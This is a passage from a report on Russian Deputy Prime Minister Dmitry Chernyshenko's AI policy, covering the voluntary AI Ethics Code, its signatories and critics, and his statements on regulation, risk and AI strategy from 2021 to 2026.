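At the launch, Chernyshenko said that more than 100 organisations would sign by the end of 2021. A month later, after eight more had joined at the AI Journey conference, he told Kommersant that the total was 25 and he still expected about 100 by the end of the year. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website gives the total after the conference as about 30. Its news list shows no further signing ceremony until 2022, so the year-end total was probably about 70 short of his forecast.

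| Date | Signatories | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 25, or about 30 | Chernyshenko; AI Alliance |
| November 2022 | 113 | Chernyshenko |
| 2023 | Over 200 | Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank |
| July 2024 | Over 400 | AI Alliance |
| September 2024 | 820 | National Center for AI Development |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | AI Alliance |

In November 2022, almost eleven months after his deadline, Chernyshenko announced at AI Journey that the Code had more than 100 signatories. He attended a ceremony there at which 12 more organisations signed, including Russian Railways, the steelmaker Severstal and the petrochemical company Sibur. According to the AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, he called the Code the key guideline for developing safe AI in Russia and said that AI development should focus exclusively on people's interests,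 quality of life and well-being.

This growth came late but was fast for a voluntary Russian code. A December 2019 code on the ethical use of data had attracted 40 companies in almost two years, according to TASS.

Much of the later growth came from mass signings. According to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), 423 organisations joined at a single technology congress in September 2024. They made up more than half of the new total of 820. Subtracting them leaves 397, slightly fewer than the "over 400" the alliance had announced in July, so the published totals are not exact. About two-thirds of the 1,294 signatories on the site in April 2026 had joined after Chernyshenko gave up most of the AI portfolio in May 2024. The total reflects the organisers' success in recruiting, but it does not measure how many signatories changed the way they worked.

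### Who checks compliance

The Code sets no fines or other penalties for breaking it, and it has no procedure for suspending signatories or removing them from the register. Signatories do not have to publish reports on what they have done.

The commission set up a working group to draw up criteria for compliance and assess signatories against them. The group's listed members include people from Sberbank, Skolkovo and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, all among the first organisations to sign. Neznamov of Sberbank belongs to the group and chairs the commission. Signatories therefore assess one another, and Sberbank has a strong position among the assessors. Members of the public can report unethical uses of AI through the website. The site's news covers signings, recommendations, awards and elections to the commission, but no finding against a signatory.

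The government could also have applied pressure. Chernyshenko told Kommersant that the government would recommend that federal and regional authorities, research organisations and state companies bring all their AI projects into line with the ethical principles. He said it would also use the yearly ethics forum to assess how quickly the principles were spreading. Even if every state body accepted the recommendation, someone would still have to decide whether a given project complied.

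### Critics and the case for soft law

On the day of the signing, Serebryanikova told TASS that companies and the government needed working procedures as well as a declaration, and that life would hardly improve unless they applied the written norms. At the forum, Yakov Somov, director of the education company Lektorium, argued that a start-up should ignore ethics, look for profit and leave ethical questions to the state and large corporations. Kommersant noted that Russian companies did not yet set ethical requirements for the developers they hired.

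Other critics objected to the Code's wording. Chernyshenko had listed precise wording among its key principles, along with transparency and the protection of human rights. Ten months later, Ludmila Bogatyreva of the Polylog agency complained that many broad phrases, such as "reasonably applicable", made the rules hard to understand, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*. The Code uses this phrase to limit a person's ability to cancel or prevent a significant decision by an AI system. A bank that let an algorithm refuse loans could decide for itself that human review was not reasonably applicable and still comply with the text.

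Some supporters of the Code had similar worries. Sergey Izrailit of Skolkovo, later a member of the commission, said that interpreting it took a great deal of common sense and that its provisions needed to become more concrete. Alexander Tormasov, the rector of Innopolis University, proposed doing this by having developers back any claim that a system was ethical with tests, such as whether a loan algorithm gave acceptable results regardless of sex and nationality. Different people would write the tests, run them, update them and check the results. The Code recommends developing methods and checklists, but it does not require such tests.

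Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime made a broader criticism in a study summarised in a newsletter from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). They called unenforceable self-regulation a "regulatory gift" from the Russian government to its technology industry. They argued that the government gave it deliberately, believing that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. They warned of "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethical promises to look responsible without changing what it does.

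Several signatories openly said that the Code was good for their image. Krainov said that it helped developers avoid repeating mistakes, but also that it let companies tell society "we are good". Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft called the signing a declaration and, in a good sense, an advertising campaign. These remarks show that signing could benefit a company whether or not it changed its behavior. They do not prove ethics washing, since a company that wants a good reputation may also deserve it.

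Defenders of the Code replied that the field was changing too quickly for strict law. The Code is soft law, meaning rules that organisations agree to follow but that no court enforces. Although Serebryanikova had doubts about declarations, she defended self-regulation as a stage before state regulation, because ethical norms call for judgement and are hard to turn into rigid rules. Arshavsky thought that compulsion would kill everything good in the project. Ibragimov, whom Kommersant identified as a vice-president of MTS, expected the Code to gain legal weight gradually, because its rules could become business custom, a source of law in Russia, if enough companies followed them. That argument depends on companies following the rules, but the register records only that they have signed.

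The commission has since answered part of the complaint about vagueness by issuing more detailed recommendations on self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital simulations. The AI Alliance has also published a separate ethics code for medicine. Some signatories wrote their own rules, and HSE University was the first Russian university to approve a declaration of principles for creating and using AI, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2024). In late 2023, Putin called for an update to the national Code, The Moscow Times (2023) reported.

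This guidance is no more binding than the Code. It makes the principles easier to apply, but it can also narrow them. For example, the commission said in a published answer that telling people they are dealing with AI is desirable but should not be a universal requirement.

Olga Minaeva of ABBYY suggested that in sensitive fields such as medicine, the government could direct state companies to work only with AI developers that had adopted the voluntary Code and followed it. Chernyshenko said in the same Kommersant supplement that the government was not considering compulsory rules, at least until it saw direct risks of ethical violations.

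## What he said about regulation, ethics and risk

In his public statements from 2021 to 2024, Chernyshenko was consistently reluctant to make AI rules compulsory. He wanted Russia to remove legal obstacles to AI and rely on companies' ethical promises, and he hoped to make the country the best place in the world to develop AI. He spoke much less often about risk, and when he did, he mostly meant discrimination, public distrust and cyberattacks.

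### His speeches at AI Journey, 2020 to 2023

Sber's AI Journey conference combines technical talks and product launches with politics. More than 52,000 people from 125 countries registered for it in 2021, according to CNA's *Highlights of Issue 27* (2021). Putin often speaks there and sets tasks for the government. Chernyshenko supervised much of the work that followed. The audience included companies he wanted to take up state grants and sign the AI Code of Ethics.

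A search of Russian and English sources found no speech by Chernyshenko at the 2020 conference. Putin told the government that year to continue its legal experiments with AI. CNA reported that he also mentioned a nearly finished law to give developers access to large datasets, including the state's own, and said it must not lead to leaks of personal information.

On 11 November 2021, the second day of that year's conference, Chernyshenko said that AI would make digital transformation six to seven times more effective. He used "effectiveness" to mean speed, quality, personalisation, economic return and objectivity. These have no common unit, so nobody could check the figure. He was still using it in May 2023, according to TASS's *Around 800 Russian companies work in AI*. He also forecast that Russia would rank seventh in the world for volume of research by 2025 and fourth by 2030 if growth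 continued at the same rate.

The next day, Putin complained to the conference that the government was unacceptably slow to help companies modernise. He wanted it to remove excessive barriers to AI as quickly as possible.

Chernyshenko spoke at a business breakfast on 24 November 2022. Interfax reported only economic forecasts from it, and no decision on regulation. He also attended a signing ceremony for the Code at the conference. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the 2023 conference was the first since its release. The search found no speech by Chernyshenko there, and his known statements from that year come from other events.

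### Binding law or voluntary rules

Chernyshenko supported some legislation. In an order of 19 August 2020, the government approved a "concept" for regulating AI and robotics until 2024, a statement of policy rather than a law. Oksana Tarasenko, who ran the federal AI project under him, then told TASS that officials were planning about 80 legal acts. Some would cover general subjects such as personal data and civil liability, and others would help industries where existing rules stood in the way of AI. Chernyshenko promised a roadmap of further bills at a meeting of the Federation Council's digital economy council, according to Buzanakova's *Chernyshenko*, an undated report probably from 2021.

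Much of this "regulation" meant loosening rules. On 7 December 2021, Chernyshenko told the Internet Governance Forum that regulatory barriers to AI in the economy "must be removed". According to CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), he cited the Code as an example of Russia's work on this. A voluntary code cannot repeal a law, so the example makes more sense if he saw the Code as a way to avoid new barriers.

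By July 2022 his office was describing a national regulatory system that would allow "largescale and safe" use of AI and make Russia the world's best jurisdiction for developing it, as Interfax reported. That September he said the new National Center for AI Development would also evaluate official documents on regulation.

After ChatGPT appeared, Russian policy changed more on funding than on law. In September 2023 Putin ordered yearly budget funding for AI research, including work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders State Support for AI as Race Heats Up* (2023). Later that month Mishustin held a government session on revising the National AI Strategy. Chernyshenko said there that the new version would include computing infrastructure, science, training and help with adoption, and that about 5,000 organisations would get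 support and cheaper or easier access to computing power. His position on law was the same as before ChatGPT, if anything stated more confidently. He said Russia had and intended to keep "one of the most favourable regulatory environments in the world", according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*.

In December 2021, some members of the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, sought more regulation. They drafted a bill that would sort robots into four classes of danger, create a register of models and ban certain autonomous armed robots. They sent it for comment to the economic and digital ministries, which both worked on programmes that Chernyshenko supervised. The search found no response from him to the bill.

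In April 2024, a month before Chernyshenko gave up most of the portfolio, Alexander Khinshtein, chairman of the State Duma's information policy committee, called for a separate AI law. Khinshtein welcomed the ethical declarations that businesses had accepted but thought them insufficient. According to Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024), he said that only two Russian laws dealt with AI, and only by reference. Tarasenko had described 80 acts, although her figure may have included government orders as well as laws.

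### Test regimes and liability

Russia's main legal tool for new technology was the experimental legal regime, often called a regulatory sandbox. In March 2020, Mishustin introduced a bill to create such regimes for AI and other technologies (Baydakova, 2020, *Russian Prime Minister Introduces Bill to Allow Fintech Sandboxes, Blockchain Included*).

In a sandbox, a company whose product conflicts with a rule applies for an exemption. If the authorities agree, they suspend the rule for that company for a set time, usually in a set area and with conditions to protect the public. For example, a company testing driverless lorries might need an exemption from the rule that every vehicle must have a driver. The test gives officials evidence on whether to change the rule for everyone.

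Sandboxes suited Chernyshenko's general approach because they remove barriers without requiring parliament to settle the whole question first. The search found no speech in which he discussed them, and no statement from him on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Liability matters most in sandbox tests, because the suspended rule may be the one that would have protected a victim. Tarasenko put civil liability in her first group of planned acts, so the government had at least recognised the problem by 2020.

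### Data, generative AI and foreign models

Putin made the public case for giving developers data more than Chernyshenko did. At AI Journey in 2021 he said that a monopoly on data would limit competition, so businesses and researchers needed access to the state's anonymised databases, with firm guarantees of privacy. A month later the Ministry of Economic Development had a draft law for a national data system that set out how companies and universities working on AI could get access.

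Chernyshenko's known statements on these subjects are about protecting data and government systems. In December 2021 he called for common international rules on personal data that would balance the rights and duties of everyone online. In April 2024 he called defending government systems and people's data against cyberattacks a key challenge of a data-based economy, according to Interfax's *Russia's Data Economy project provides over 130 bln rubles*. The remedies he listed were technical, including anti-fraud systems and quantum encryption.

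He talked about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in terms of national achievement. At a forum on digital sovereignty in February 2024, he said that Russia was introducing domestic neural networks into government services. www1.ru's report of the speech, *Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko* (2024), ranked Russia fourth in the world by number of generative models, a ranking that does not measure their quality.

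That same month, Russian experts were debating whether the law should require labels on AI-generated content. www1.ru's *Tightening the Screws on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cited a non-profit organisation's count of 4,000 fakes on the Russian internet in 2023, though it did not attribute all of them to AI. The search found no statement by Chernyshenko on labelling. Parliament took up the question after his first term. In November 2025 a Duma committee advanced a bill requiring labels on synthetic video, according to the law firm KKMP, and a companion bill would introduce penalties.

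In March 2024 Chernyshenko said that Russia was relying on AI as the main driver of technological independence, TASS reported. In April he said the government must move all state IT infrastructure, and most companies, to domestic products. The search found no call from him to ban foreign AI models. He also favoured cooperation with foreign partners. The research plans he presented in September 2023 provided for more than 300 projects by 2030, some with foreign participants.

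### The dangers he named

Chernyshenko made his fullest known remarks on risk at the signing of the Code in October 2021, when he warned that one faulty system could affect a huge number of people. According to TASS, he listed the values to protect as human rights and well-being, trust, reliability, safety and service to people. In 2024 he also named cyberattacks as a risk, and his emphasis on independence implied that reliance on foreign suppliers was another. All of these concern either the people who use AI systems or the country's ability to keep them running.

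The search found no statement from him about humans losing control of AI, or about the March 2023 open letter in which researchers and executives asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. The letter was known in Russian policy circles; HSE University's *Регулирование искусственного интеллекта* (2024) cites it in a briefing on the first AI rules around the world.

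Other Russian leaders were more willing to discuss AI's dangers. At AI Journey in 2020 Putin compared AI to nuclear energy, whose effects depend on how carefully people use it, according to a transcript of the discussion. In November 2021 Oleg Syromolotov, a deputy foreign minister, warned about terrorists using AI. The contrast was sharpest at the government session of September 2023, where Chernyshenko praised Russia's favourable rules. Mishustin said there that officials must introduce AI extremely carefully, listen to people's opinions and use only systems that had proved safe, according to TASS's *PM Mishustin calls for careful, responsible AI implementation*. He was referring to schools, hospitals and social services, where many people distrusted the technology. News agencies choose which remarks to quote, so the difference between the two men may be smaller than it looks.

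When Chernyshenko did mention strong AI, he presented it as a goal. At AI Journey in 2024, he announced a competition for new research centres whose tasks would include creating the conditions for strong AI, according to HSE University's *HSE'S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ*. Under the Code he had promoted three years earlier, the state should control the use of such systems. The search found no explanation from him of how the state would do so.

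### Light regulation and the charge of censorship

The best argument for his approach is that anyone who wrote a detailed AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT, might have had to start again two years later. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more than large ones, and Chernyshenko said in May 2023 that about 90 per cent of Russia's roughly 800 AI companies were promising start-ups. Sanctions had already made it harder for them to get chips. His successor, Dmitry Grigorenko, accepted much of this reasoning. In February 2025 the government ruled out AI legislation for the next two years, because early restrictions could slow development and Russia could learn from other countries' experience, according to www1.ru's *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* (2025).

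Chernyshenko said in 2021 that the government would not consider compulsory rules until it saw direct risks of ethical violations. The weak point of this approach is deciding when that condition has been met. The search found no statement of who would look for those risks or how serious they would have to be. People harmed by an AI system in the meantime would have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

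A more serious criticism, made in a Moscow Times commentary after AI Journey in 2023, is that Russian talk of AI ethics serves state control of information. Putin had said at the event that models such as ChatGPT reflected Western ethics and norms "to which we object", and he planned to take up the issue during Russia's presidency of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The commentary predicted that he would use "AI ethics" to promote standards that protect authoritarian governments, probably with China's help. Under China's existing standards, "ethical" can mean acceptable to the authorities, and developers must randomly sample their training text and reject any data in which more than 5 per cent of the samples are problematic.

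Some evidence supports the charge. Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, confirmed that it was testing how neural networks could help control information the authorities consider illegal, according to the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). The digital ministry later proposed rules that could restrict or ban foreign models in the name of "traditional values", according to *Russia Proposes Restrictions on Foreign AI Models Like ChatGPT and Gemini*, a report by Ukraine's United24 Media based on Reuters. But a government commission approved a draft AI law, announced by Grigorenko's office, that would not ban foreign models, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

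None of this shows that Chernyshenko meant the Code as a tool of censorship, and the search found no statement in which he asked developers to build political or moral limits into their models. But while he argued for light rules for companies, he offered no comparable argument for limiting the state's use of AI. The Code also contains nothing on mass surveillance, an omission that matters more now that he oversees the communications regulator.

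### From the science sessions to the strategy revision

After May 2024, Chernyshenko's AI Journey speeches narrowed to research, the part of AI policy he was still responsible for. In 2024 he led a session on the results of the state-funded research centres. He announced new centres that would work on strong AI and on large foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many tasks. A new project office called SAPFIR would oversee them.

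On 21 November 2025 Chernyshenko opened the conference's science day. By then Russia had selected 13 research teams, and a fourth round of grants was to follow, according to TASS's *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project*. The third group of centres was working on ten research areas that scientists from 36 countries had chosen over a year of discussions. He called for honest and open science and said that Russia had "its own path". He likened its work with foreign scientists to the Soviet Union's training of doctors from Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

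Chernyshenko returned to AI Journey in November 2026, in charge of the whole portfolio. On 26 November Putin proposed updating the National AI Strategy, which now runs to 2036, so that people and autonomous systems could work together and the economy, management and social services could adapt to this. The next day Chernyshenko announced that the government would revise the strategy, according to ПРАЙМ's *Чернышенко анонсировал актуализацию стратегии развития ИИ в России* (2026). The article quotes him on only one part of the strategy, its target for economic growth.

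He also said that AI was becoming smarter, more autonomous and, "most importantly", cheaper, and that business growth depended less and less on staff numbers. The cabinet was trying to hand whole work processes to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, and he thought it was succeeding fairly well, according to ПРАЙМ. The search found nothing in his November 2026 speeches about who would check the agents' work or what they must not do. He was more cautious about science, doubting that AI would replace scientists very soon, though he called AI's role as a "co-author" of discoveries the main trend of 2026, according to Вести's *Чернышенко рассказал, заменит ли ИИ ученых* (2026).
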